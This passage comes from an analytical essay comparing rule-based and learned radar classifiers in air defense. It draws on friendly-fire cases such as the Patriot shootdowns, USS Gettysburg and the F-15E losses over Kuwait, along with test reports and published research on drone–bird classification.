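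### When many rules interact

The toy rule is readable partly because it is alone. Real systems have many rules, and some use the results of others.

Rules that are each sensible can combine to cause an error that nobody would foresee from reading any one of them. Suppose one rule labels a track hostile if it leaves the safe-passage corridor and gives no IFF reply. A second keeps any hostile label for 20 seconds, so that labels don't flicker when readings are noisy. A third engages hostile tracks that come within 40 km. A jet with a dead transponder swerves out of the corridor for five seconds to avoid a storm, then returns. Ten seconds later it crosses the 40 km line, still labeled hostile, and the system fires.

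Engineers knew about this problem early on. In a 1987 article on automated doctrine in naval combat systems, quoted by Montgomery, John Gersh warned that one doctrine statement's action can be another's criterion, as when identification feeds into engagement. He added that the order and timing in which the computer compares tracks with statements could sometimes produce "unexpected results". Michael Lindemann of the Naval Surface Weapons Center replied that Aegis could have as many as 75 active statements, with "no simple way for the commander, or operator, to gain a comprehensive understanding" of them. Seventy-five statements form 2,775 pairs, not counting larger groups.

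The Navy wanted a predictable response and set up a working group to standardize the statements, but this doesn't seem to have solved the problem. More than thirty years later, combat-systems operators told Montgomery that they did not fully trust Aegis to act without human approval. She attributes much of their distrust to not understanding how the statements interact. She names only one of the officers she interviewed, so this is weak evidence about the fleet, but it agrees with what Lindemann expected.

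The Patriot launcher order over Karbala is a real example. The standby rule and the automatic-mode rule were both simple, and anyone who wrote them side by side could have seen that together they made an order to get ready act as an order to fire.

Defenders of rules can answer that a computer could search the combinations that people can't. This works for simple thresholds, and it would have caught the launcher problem. The search is harder when the outcome depends on timing, the order of comparisons and what operators do in between, because engineers have to model all of these first. People can still read every statement in a large enough set of rules, but they can't predict what the whole set will do, so it loses much of the advantage that one rule has over a neural network.

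### Inputs that fail outside the rule

A correct rule can still give the wrong label when something upstream fails. The Tornado's silent IFF is one example, and the false missile track over Karbala is probably another.

Jatho and Kroll describe a third case, from July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had reassigned the airliner's old track identifier to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked what the contact with the old identifier was doing, an operator correctly answered that it was a fighter and was descending. The crew combined that answer with the airliner's path toward the ship and decided to fire. On this account, the mistake came from the rule for reusing track identifiers, which nobody would think to check for dangerous flight profiles, and not from any classification rule.

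This objection doesn't by itself favor learned classifiers, because they depend on their inputs too. The toy learned function treats a dead transponder as evidence of a missile, just as the toy rule does. But a short rule lists everything it depends on, so an engineer can check what happens to the label if each input fails. In the toy rule, IFF is the only input that can go silent and still count toward the missile label, and the Tornado's problem was with its IFF. This check can't find problems with anything missing from the list, such as track identifiers or interference from a neighboring radar.

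### What happened when the Army repaired Patriot

The repairs after 2003 are the best available test of the claim that people can fix rules one condition at a time. Most of the public evidence comes from the annual reports of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

DOT&E's assessment for 2004, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, said that the last operational test before the war and the war itself had revealed significant problems, which the Army was addressing through upgrades. The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. DOT&E wanted Patriot tested in joint and coalition exercises with many different types of aircraft.

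To test whether new criteria still catch anti-radiation missiles, the Army also needed a target that flew like one. *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, DOT&E's 2006 assessment, reports that the Army had not yet flown the required test against such a target. The Army had obtained a suitable one through the Navy, but it was diverted to a higher priority. DOT&E also recommended upgrading the simulators to model IFF.

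In December 2007 the Army tried a flight test to verify improvements to the classification algorithm. According to DOT&E's 2008 assessment, both targets failed shortly after launch, so the test produced no result. In a separate exercise, Patriot detected and tracked a realistic anti-radiation missile target, but the operator classified it by hand and the crew made procedural errors, so the Army can't have learned much about automatic classification from the exercise.

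Ground tests of the next upgrade in November and December 2008 were more revealing. According to DOT&E's 2009 assessment, Patriot met most of its objectives but sometimes misclassified targets, engaged ones it should have left alone, or failed to engage ones it should have attacked. These were developmental tests, meant to find faults before soldiers get the software, and DOT&E gave no counts or causes. Still, the failures show that five years of repair had not removed the general problem. The Army could not test the new Mode 5 IFF during these trials because the Federal Aviation Administration had safety concerns about its signals.

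Later upgrades did not improve steadily either. After testing the PDB-7 version in 2012 and early 2013, DOT&E reported that it performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. This resembles the threshold table, where a repair that helps with one track hurts with another, but the comparison may not hold because the details are in a classified report and DOT&E blamed part of the trouble on the engagement procedures that crews used against some threats.

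Operator training was a recurring weakness. DOT&E's 2007 assessment noted that an earlier upgrade required more expertise for some operations than Army training provided. *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, DOT&E's assessment for 2014, reported that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, that there was no money to fix this, and that management had decided to accept the risk to the next operational test.

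In 2015, DOT&E was still recommending a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target and testing in joint exercises with many aircraft types. It had been asking for the joint exercises for about eleven years. The next upgrade, PDB-8, was supposed to help Patriot tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, according to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system*. DOT&E reported that the Army finished its operational test in November 2017. The results are in a classified report that DOT&E issued in April 2018, so the public can't tell whether the upgrade worked.

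Hawley, who was closer to the tests than most people who have written publicly about them, wrote in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script and operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. He gives no numbers and doesn't separate software errors from crew errors. He also credits the Army with adding oversight to engagement decisions, accepting that the system is not always right, and beginning to teach trainees how to question a classification. Still, his account and DOT&E's agree on the main point that readable rules did not lead to a quick or complete repair.

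### Reading the rule in time

Even if rules are easier to repair than networks, the Patriot record undermines the assumption that people will use that advantage. The Army could edit its rules at any time, but it was short of the targets, simulators, crowded airspace and time with trained crews that it needed to test the edits. A learned classifier would need the same resources for testing. The record does not refute the claim that rules are easier to repair, because no comparable public record exists for a learned classifier in the same role.

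Hawley thinks the way the Pentagon buys weapons makes this worse. Most serious evaluation comes just before formal milestones, when development is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to redesign. A rule's readability is most useful much earlier, when a planner can compare its region with the local routes on paper. It helps very little at the moment of firing, because a crew with a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to decide can't go through the criteria, and the symbol would look the same if a neural network had produced it.

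ARI wants every military AI system to come with a document listing its training data, the conditions in which developers validated it, its known failure modes and the uses it is unsuitable for. The same idea could also apply to rule-based systems. If Patriot had come with one in 2003, the document should have listed a friendly jet with a failed transponder descending toward a battery as a known failure mode. To write that entry, somebody would have had to check Patriot's classification criteria against the procedures for returning aircraft before the war.

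## The case for learned classifiers

A real missile could have the same four readings as the friendly jet that defeated the toy rule. No choice of thresholds would then separate the two, so the classifier needs other information. A strike jet is roughly 15 meters long, while many anti-radiation missiles are four or five, and a jet engine has spinning blades that a rocket motor lacks. Radar echoes can reveal both differences, but they come as long strings of noisy numbers that change whenever the object turns. People struggle to write tests for data like that, whereas a computer can fit a function to examples.

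Small drones make the problem worse, because birds have similar speeds, heights and echo strengths. Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, report that classifiers relying on movement alone can perform poorly for this reason. Some of them work for Thales, whose Gamekeeper drone-detection radar followed between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour at six sites in Britain and France. Most of these tracks were birds, cars and other harmless objects. Movement also takes time to observe, and *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar* (2023) lists longer processing and shorter recognition range as drawbacks of classifying from an object's path.

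### Length and moving parts

A radar that transmits a wide band of frequencies can separate echoes from points that are close together in distance. The smallest separation it can resolve is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 300 MHz gives half a meter. At that resolution, an aircraft fills many distance cells instead of one. The list of echo strengths along the radar's line of sight is called a high-resolution range profile.

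*Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) gives a profile's value at distance r as HRRP(r) = Σ σ(r, φ), where σ is the strength of the reflection from a point and the sum runs over the directions φ inside the beam. Strong reflectors make peaks in the profile, and weak ones leave dips.

At half-meter resolution, a 15-meter jet flying straight at the radar fills about 30 cells and a 4-meter missile about 8. A programmer could add length to the toy rule as a fifth test, so range profiles don't automatically favor learned classifiers. Finer distinctions are harder to write as rules. An Airbus A320 is about 37.6 meters long and an A319 about 33.8, but an A320 pointing 26 degrees away from the line to the radar has the same nose-to-tail length in the profile as an A319 seen head-on (37.6 × cos 26° = 33.8). To tell them apart, a programmer would need to know the pattern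 of peaks for each type at each viewing angle.

Given enough examples, a network can fit those patterns. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) uses 5,661 measured profiles of five airliner types, including these two, for each jamming setting. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026), classifiers given the viewing angle outperformed those without it on data from ships and ground vehicles. A radar can't measure the angle directly, but estimated angles also worked well.

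Profiles are also quick to collect. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms ground images from a moving radar, has to combine echoes over a longer period, as *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) points out. The same paper describes jamming as a weakness of profiles, because a jammer's signals add to the real echoes.

An object approaching a radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v / λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength, and its moving parts add shifts of their own. The body of a drone flying at 10 m/s toward a radar with a 23 cm wavelength shifts the echo by about 87 Hz. If the drone's 11 cm rotor blades turn 100 times a second, their tips move at 69 m/s and add shifts of up to 600 Hz on either side of the body's. Radar engineers call these added shifts micro-Doppler. A two-bladed rotor looks the same every half turn, so the pattern repeats 200 times a second and the spectrum has lines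 about 200 Hz apart. A bird's wings move differently and don't produce this regular set of lines. Jet engines can also leave lines in the echo when the radar has a view of their spinning blades.

However, rotor echoes are faint. Ahmad and colleagues put them 15 to 20 decibels below the echo from the drone's body, or 30 to 100 times weaker. They fade with distance, and plastic blades or blade guards weaken them further. Air-conditioning units and roof fans produce similar lines. A written test for lines 200 Hz apart would therefore miss many drones and flag some buildings, so a classifier has to weigh faint lines against everything else in the echo.

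### From labeled echoes to scores

To train such a classifier, for example, White, Jahangir and colleagues at the University of Birmingham flew two models of small DJI drone in loops in front of a radar overlooking the city, and recorded birds that happened to fly past (*Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification*, 2023). They knew which tracks were drones because they had flown them, but they had to judge the bird tracks by eye, keeping only those that looked unambiguous.

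They then turned the echoes into spectrograms, pictures that plot frequency shift against time and use color to show the strength of the echo. To make them, a computer divided each recording into overlapping 280-millisecond slices and calculated how much energy came back at each frequency shift. Each training picture covered about 5.5 seconds. The team used 1,621 pictures for training, 957 for testing, and a small third group to help decide when to stop training.

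The classifier was AlexNet, a convolutional neural network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs. Its early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, and each grid gives a high number where the picture matches its pattern, such as an edge or a stripe. Later layers combine these numbers into larger patterns. The Birmingham team kept the early layers as they were and retrained only the final ones, which use these patterns to classify the picture.

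The last layer produces one number for each class, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to one. If the numbers are 2 for drone and 0.5 for bird, the drone score is e² / (e² + e^0.5), or about 0.82. Training then works as it did for the toy learned function, except that the computer adjusts the weights after every batch of 32 pictures. When one class is rare, engineers can raise the penalty for mistakes on it. *EchoHawk* (2026), which describes a system that recognizes drones by sound, does this because drones are the minority in its data.

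The Birmingham team trained the network nine times from different random starting points and got accuracies between 88.6 and 91.1 percent. Both drone models were too small for their rotors to leave useful lines, the best-known clue, so the network did this without them.

### Comparisons on the same data

Research has moved strongly toward learned methods. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) reports that nearly all modern methods for classifying aerial vehicles use machine learning, though it lists long processing delays as a drawback. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift for radar images, from physical models to hand-designed features to features learned by networks. But popularity among researchers is weak evidence that learned classifiers work better, and a comparison of both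 methods on the same tracks from the same radar is more useful.

White and colleagues compared a neural network with a hand-designed measurement, the width of the main peak in the spectrum. For each time slice, they found the strongest echo outside the ground clutter and measured the width over which it stayed at least 5 decibels above the noise. Single birds usually gave wider peaks that fluctuated more than those of single drones. A simple classifier fitted to this measurement was right about 83 percent of the time when the spectrogram contained one object. When recordings with several objects were added, accuracy dropped by up to about 18 percent, and some versions of the measurement did little better than chance. The network scored 89 percent on the mixed recordings.

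This is decent evidence that a network copes better with clutter than one simple measurement does. It is weaker evidence that a network would beat a good set of rules, since an experienced engineer would use more than peak width. The drones also flew closer to the radar than the birds did, with all but three flights within 2 km. The network could have learned to use differences in signal strength caused by distance, which would not help it recognize a drone farther away.

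Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison on tracks in *LSTM-Transformer Hybrid Network for UAV-Bird Classification Using Radar Track Information*. They recorded 904 birds and 218 drones with a search radar that updated every two seconds. The speeds and echo strengths of the two groups overlapped heavily. The baseline was a set of boosted decision trees, which combine many small yes-or-no tests. It used five hand-designed measurements, such as average speed and variation in heading. The competing networks received the raw sequence of positions, speeds and echo strengths.

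| Classifier | Length of track | Accuracy | Drones recognized | Birds labeled as drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, five designed measurements | 60 seconds | 89.6% | 63.8% | 4.7% |
| Combined network | 60 seconds | 98.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Combined network | 10 seconds | 89.1% | 56.0% | 2.7% |
| Simpler network (LSTM only) | 10 seconds | 80.1% | 0% | 0% |

On one-minute tracks, the combined network recognized more drones and mislabeled fewer birds, so its lead doesn't come from a lower threshold for labeling a track a drone. On ten-second tracks, it missed almost half the drones. Accuracy can be misleading, as the last row shows. The simpler network labeled every track a bird and still scored 80 percent, because 80 percent of the test tracks were birds.

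The boosted trees are the closest thing in this study to a rule-based classifier, but a computer chose their thresholds, so the result mainly favors learned features over designed ones. The test set was also small, with 84 drone segments, and came from one radar. *Classification of UAV and bird target in low-altitude airspace*, from 2019, offers an explicit alternative that estimates how often an object switches between types of motion and uses that number to decide whether it is a bird. Jiang and colleagues cite it but did not run it on their tracks.

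The clearest evidence that learned methods can outperform a traditional one comes from cameras. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. In its tests, two learned detectors produced far fewer false positives than a carefully tuned traditional method that looks for blobs in the picture. A separate network for classifying objects, trained on 680,000 labeled pictures, was right 98.2 percent of the time. Air-defense crews already use cameras to confirm radar tracks, and researchers are combining the two sensors. Nucum (2025), in *Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones*, combined a network for rotor spectrograms with another for camera images and tested the system on real recordings, including drones built to look like birds.

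Public evidence is thinnest on telling an aircraft from a missile, the decision that went wrong over Kuwait. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) come closest to addressing it in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*. They trained several classifiers to distinguish eight types of aerial target, including fighters, bombers, airliners and missiles, from short stretches of movement and echo strength. The classifiers got 88 percent right. No suitable public dataset existed, so the researchers generated their own, and the figure measures performance on simulated targets. They also note that earlier military studies each used a private dataset, which makes the results hard to compare. They used learned classifiers only for the type of target and wrote rules to judge whether it was hostile.

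A fair test for air defense would need recorded tracks of real aircraft and realistic missiles, with whole flights kept out of training. Professional rule writers should write the rule-based classifier, with as much time to tune it as the network's designers get. The two classifiers should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Outsiders can't run this test on Patriot because its criteria are secret.

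### What is in service

It is much harder to establish which fielded systems use learned classification. For the Gamekeeper radar, for example, Ahmad and colleagues published detailed results for learned classifiers running on its data, but they warn that the algorithms were experimental. The commercial product uses a proprietary classifier, and their results do not represent its performance.

Product lists don't settle the matter either. *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs* (2024) lists commercial drone-detection radars from several countries and reviews research on learned classifiers, but a listed radar doesn't necessarily use any of the reviewed methods. Patents are also inconclusive, because a patent doesn't establish that anyone has deployed the invention. MITRE's *System and Methods for Implementing an Unmanned Aircraft Tracking System* (2025) covers a classifier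 that separates drones from birds with an "N-dimensional hypercube", a box with a range on each of several measurements. This resembles the region of the toy rule more than a neural network.

Hawley wrote in 2007 that developers were trying to fix Patriot's classification errors with artificial intelligence and better recognition of aircraft that don't answer IFF. This shows interest almost twenty years ago but doesn't establish that today's software uses a learned classifier. The manufacturer or the military would have to confirm fielded use by saying what a particular software version does. Without such statements, the case for learned classifiers rests on experiments, and outsiders can't check it against a service record.

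### Answers to the charge of opacity

Advocates can argue that testers don't need to read a network's reasons, because they can run the classifier on thousands of labeled tracks and count its mistakes. This is their answer to critics who object that nobody can read those reasons. General Mike Murray, who led the U.S. Army's modernization command, made a version of this argument in a 2021 radio interview that Jatho and Kroll quote. If a gunner had to identify 90 percent of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, Murray said, he couldn't imagine a well-trained algorithm failing to beat that score. A person would still check the answer before firing.

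Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that is right 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a trained person. They object that such success rates come from narrow experiments. A soldier under fire can't tell from the average whether the system is right about a particular object, and may stop questioning the system.

The size of the test also matters. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). To show that it mislabels fewer than one in 10,000 friendly aircraft as missiles, a tester needs about 30,000 independent friendly tracks with no such errors. A thousand slices of one flight don't count as a thousand independent cases. If slices from one recording end up in both the training and test data, the classifier can also score well by recognizing that day's background noise. *EchoHawk*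 includes a cautionary study of this leakage between recording sessions.

Ahmad and colleagues tested an experimental learned classifier on 25 drone flights, with about four hours of recording and more than 55,000 tracks. It was 97 percent accurate but raised 3.4 false alarms an hour, which they consider high for some uses. The hourly rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only about 14 false alarms. Advocates of learned classifiers ask people to trust measured error rates like these, and Patriot's commanders did not have one for Kuwait. Testers could count a rule's errors in the same way, so this answers the objection that networks are untestable but doesn't give them an advantage over rules.

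Advocates also claim that retraining a classifier for a new threat can be faster than rewriting rules by hand. Thales has a full digital copy of Gamekeeper's processing chain, and Ahmad and colleagues say that engineers can replay raw recordings through it, check a change quickly and then send it to radars in the field. This speeds up the testing of rules too. Retraining also needs labeled examples of the new threat, which are unlikely to be available for an enemy's new missile. Simulation may help, since one of the networks Ahmad and colleagues show was trained only on synthetic data and still recognized a real quadcopter reasonably well, though that example covers a single drone track.

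Adding a new type of target to an existing network is still a research problem. A network trained only on the new type tends to get worse at the old ones, and *P-SER* (2026) is one attempt to add classes to a range-profile network in stages. Engineers would also have to retest everything after each update, because a small shift in the weights can change labels anywhere, as it did with the toy function. Checking the claim about speed would require knowing how long it took, for a network and for a rule, to get from the first recording of a new threat to a tested update in the field. The Army's slow repairs to Patriot provide some of this evidence for rules, but there is no public record of how long it took for a network.

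Advocates can also point out that rules fail. According to Hawley, Patriot fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion, and two of them, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. People could read Patriot's logic, so these failures show that readable rules aren't sufficient for safety. But 11 engagements are too few to estimate an error rate, and a better classifier might not have prevented the loss of the F/A-18. To show that a learned classifier would have done better, someone would have to run one on the recorded tracks from that war, if the recordings exist, and on the friendly traffic that Patriot correctly left alone.

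Hawley criticized developers for pursuing "technology-centric solutions" without solving the basic problem, which was that the equipment and its crew together were not reliable enough at classifying and identifying tracks.

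## The case that the surrounding system matters more than the classifier

Hawley's complaint points to a third position in the argument over rules and learned classifiers, which is that air defenders shoot at friendly aircraft mainly because communications fail, IFF goes silent, planners leave units out and crews lack practice. If so, replacing one kind of classifier with another would leave most of the danger in place. The British inquiry into the Tornado gives this view some support, since seven of its eight contributory factors lay outside the classification criteria. But the board did not weigh the factors against each other, so the count doesn't show which one mattered most.

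### Accidents built into the arrangement

Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". He traces them to choices the Army made after the 1991 Gulf War, when it came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode, put less experienced crews at the consoles and trained them less. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

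Hawley places Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground". Its software isn't reliable enough to run alone, so a person has to step in at a few critical moments, and people who have mostly been monitoring a screen are bad at doing that. He therefore describes the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term he takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. An accident is normal, even if it is rare, when a system's characteristics make it inevitable that its parts will interact in a way nobody expected. Perrow looked for parts that affect each other in ways operators can't see, and for processes that move too fast for anyone to interrupt. The order to ready the launchers over Karbala fits both descriptions.

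Some invented numbers show why such interactions matter. Suppose a battery has four safeguards against shooting a friendly jet: IFF, a data link that shows where friendly aircraft are, the classifier, and a crew that questions odd results. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If IFF and the data link always fail together because they share a power supply, the chance rises to one in 1,000. If the classifier also fails whenever IFF does, because it treats a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, the chance is one in 100, a hundred times the original risk, even though each safeguard still fails only one time in ten.

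Hawley's claim that such accidents are inevitable is in tension with his account of "high-reliability organizations", Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's term for organizations that perform well in complex and unpredictable settings by staying wary and catching small errors early. His examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier deck operations, and he says that Patriot units don't qualify. If such organizations exist, accidents depend on how people run a system as well as on its design. Carriers have bad deployments too. The *Harry S. Truman* lost a fighter in May 2025 when a wire that stops landing aircraft failed, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists inadequate maintenance and insufficient training among the contributing factors.

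### Automation and stable surroundings

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues more broadly in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI works because the institutions around it supply plentiful data, many chances to train, and laws that companies obey. In war, information is unreliable, battles are rare, and no authority stands above both sides. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to build more institutions to support it and to use it mostly in settings that are already orderly.

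Lindsay borrows economists' distinction between substitutes, which replace something, and complements, which make the replacement useful. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage only with the help of roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. A classifier that replaces an operator's judgment likewise needs people to load codes, keep data links running, share flight plans and update the software.

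The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. He objected that programmers must make assumptions about enemy weapons to write fire-control software, and that the enemy can change some of the things they assumed on the day of battle. He also described how military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to modify it, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile-defense battle of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

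Parnas was criticizing the software of the 1980s, so his objections apply to written rules at least as much as to neural networks. Lindsay applies the concern to machine learning, but he argues from history and theory and does not measure how much any classifier's performance drops when the system around it fails. A model that could learn a new threat from very few examples would weaken Lindsay's point about data, though people would still have to keep the rest of the system working.

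Air defense differs in one way from the anarchy that Lindsay describes, because the defender's own side schedules the friendly flights, sets their routes and issues their IFF codes, even though it can't control the enemy's missiles. If Lindsay is right, friendly-fire losses should be most likely where those arrangements have lapsed, for example around a unit that has just arrived or has missed the planning. The Tornado's loss fits this, since the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and a more recent loss fits it better.

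### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* engaged two F/A-18F Super Hornets as cruise missiles while they were returning to the carrier *Truman* in the Red Sea. It fired one missile at each jet. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit it, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Hours earlier, the carrier's strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

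The Navy released its 152-page command investigation a year later with many of the conclusions redacted. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the ship's command center and did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The operators saw unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have identified those contacts as friendly. Observers on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

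The published accounts don't explain how "unknown", an identification, became "cruise missile", a classification. The ship's Aegis system may have proposed the label, or a person may have chosen it. The public evidence isn't enough to call this a classifier's error, though the investigators may know more because of the redactions.

The investigators found many other faults. The table draws on Air Force Times and on The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length.

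| Safeguard | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns and encrypted Mode 5 replies that did not appear on screen |
| Link 16, a radio network on which friendly forces share positions and tracks | Repeated dropouts, including about three hours that evening |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
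| The radar plane overhead | Radar problems during the same period |
| Planning | *Gettysburg* took no part in planning the strikes, and the air-defense briefing did not reach every unit |
| Practice together | The ship had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days |

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. It attributes this only to "one account", so the figure is less certain than the rest.

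The IFF fault changed what a silent track meant, and the crew did not know about the fault. Suppose that one friendly jet in 100 fails to answer when the equipment works. Missiles never answer, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the ship's own IFF has failed, every friendly jet seems silent too, so silence is no evidence of a missile. Every track would also pass the toy rule's IFF test. The defender's own equipment thus causes a distribution shift for both rule-based and learned classifiers.

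The investigators judged the ship's captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it. Earlier that evening, the strike group had reassigned some strike jets to defend against the incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour.

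People outside the cruiser also had a chance to intervene. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a legal officer with the strike group noticed "blue tracks", the color for friendly forces, on what others were treating as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26, so an order would have made a difference only if it came almost at once. But someone in the strike group seems to have had the correct identification while the cruiser was firing.

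U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary blames too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and too little "forceful backup" (crew members challenging a doubtful decision) on the cruiser. It doesn't mention classification. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment and proficiency.

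The Navy's remedy still included better software. A Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the problem with IFF interoperability was "not just a cruiser issue" but "across the board". Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its surface warships fought in the region, and as far as is publicly known, only *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet. That suggests the IFF problem was dangerous mainly in combination with other problems, though one accident is weak evidence of a pattern.

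### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the U.S. war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official American statement, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM did not say whether this meant ground-based missiles or fighters.

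Press reports soon suggested that a fighter had shot down the jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The EurAsian Times, reported that a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes earlier rumors that blamed a ground-based system. It found the fighter account more consistent with the damage to one jet but could not confirm it. Air Data News describes missing tails and an apparent fire in the rear fuselage, which fit a missile arriving from behind. A ground-launched missile can also hit a jet from behind, so the damage doesn't show whether the missile came from a fighter or the ground.

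The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* reports at third hand, from the Journal's story, that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when the jets appeared on radar. If that is accurate, an identification error came before the missiles were fired. This detail does not show whether a person or a computer made the error, or whether anyone tried IFF.

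No investigation result seems to be public as of early October 2026. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a tally that includes losses reported in September, still attributes the three F-15Es only to friendly fire, citing Central Command, and warns that attributions may change. There is no public evidence yet about Kuwait's communications, IFF or procedures that morning, so the case doesn't yet support the view that the surrounding system matters most, even though the crowded sky and the force on high alert resemble the Red Sea.

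### Where a better classifier could have broken the chain

People who favor better classifiers can accept every fault listed in the *Gettysburg* table and still object that a shootdown happens only if every safeguard fails, so one good classifier would have prevented it.

This reply is strongest for the Tornado. The stricter criteria that the British board wanted might have excluded it, as might a measurement of its length, if Patriot's radar could make one. Neither would have required a working transponder or a link to headquarters.

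The reply works for the F/A-18 lost over Iraq if two batteries mistook a real jet for a missile, as Central Command says, but not if the track was false from the start, as Hawley says.

A classifier that used the shape of the radar echo might have helped in the *Gettysburg* case. A Super Hornet is about 18 meters long and many anti-ship cruise missiles are about six, so the classifier could have given the crew evidence independent of IFF and Link 16. But reduced radar coverage might have left it with little data, and the crew, who fired despite several signs that the jets were friendly, could have overlooked one more label. The classifier would have needed authority to block the launch or force a second check, which would have meant changing procedure as well as software. There is too little public evidence to judge the Kuwait case.

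### What this means for choosing a classifier

Even if the surrounding system matters most, armed forces shouldn't necessarily repair IFF, data links and joint training before they debate rule-based and learned classifiers. The biggest cause of failures may also be the hardest to fix, and a modest improvement to a classifier could save more aircraft than an ambitious reform that never takes hold. Hawley himself thinks that technology "may be the easiest of all to address". In 2017, fourteen years after the Patriot shootdowns, he wrote that the Army had still not fully corrected many of its failings in training and crew experience.

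The position does suggest comparing classifiers by how they perform when the equipment around them has failed. In the example with four safeguards, halving the classifier's failure rate cuts the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 if the safeguards fail independently. If the classifier instead fails whenever IFF does, making it independent of IFF cuts the risk from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The toy rule and the toy learned function would both do badly by this measure because they treat silence as evidence of a missile. A written test for length or a network trained on echo shapes might do better.

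Lindsay's argument may favor rules where support is limited, because a ship's crew can edit them without the recordings and specialists needed to retrain a network. But someone still has to tell the crew what to change, and if their ship joins a strike group three days before a battle, they may not find out in time.

The accident investigations can't show which kind of classifier makes fewer mistakes when the links are down and there is no IFF response, because they start from a shootdown and leave out the times when the same faults did no harm. The Navy has not published how often returning jets in the Red Sea showed up as "unknown" but were not fired on. Without that count, outsiders can't estimate how much each fault added to the risk.

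## How rare threats among friendly traffic change the value of an alarm

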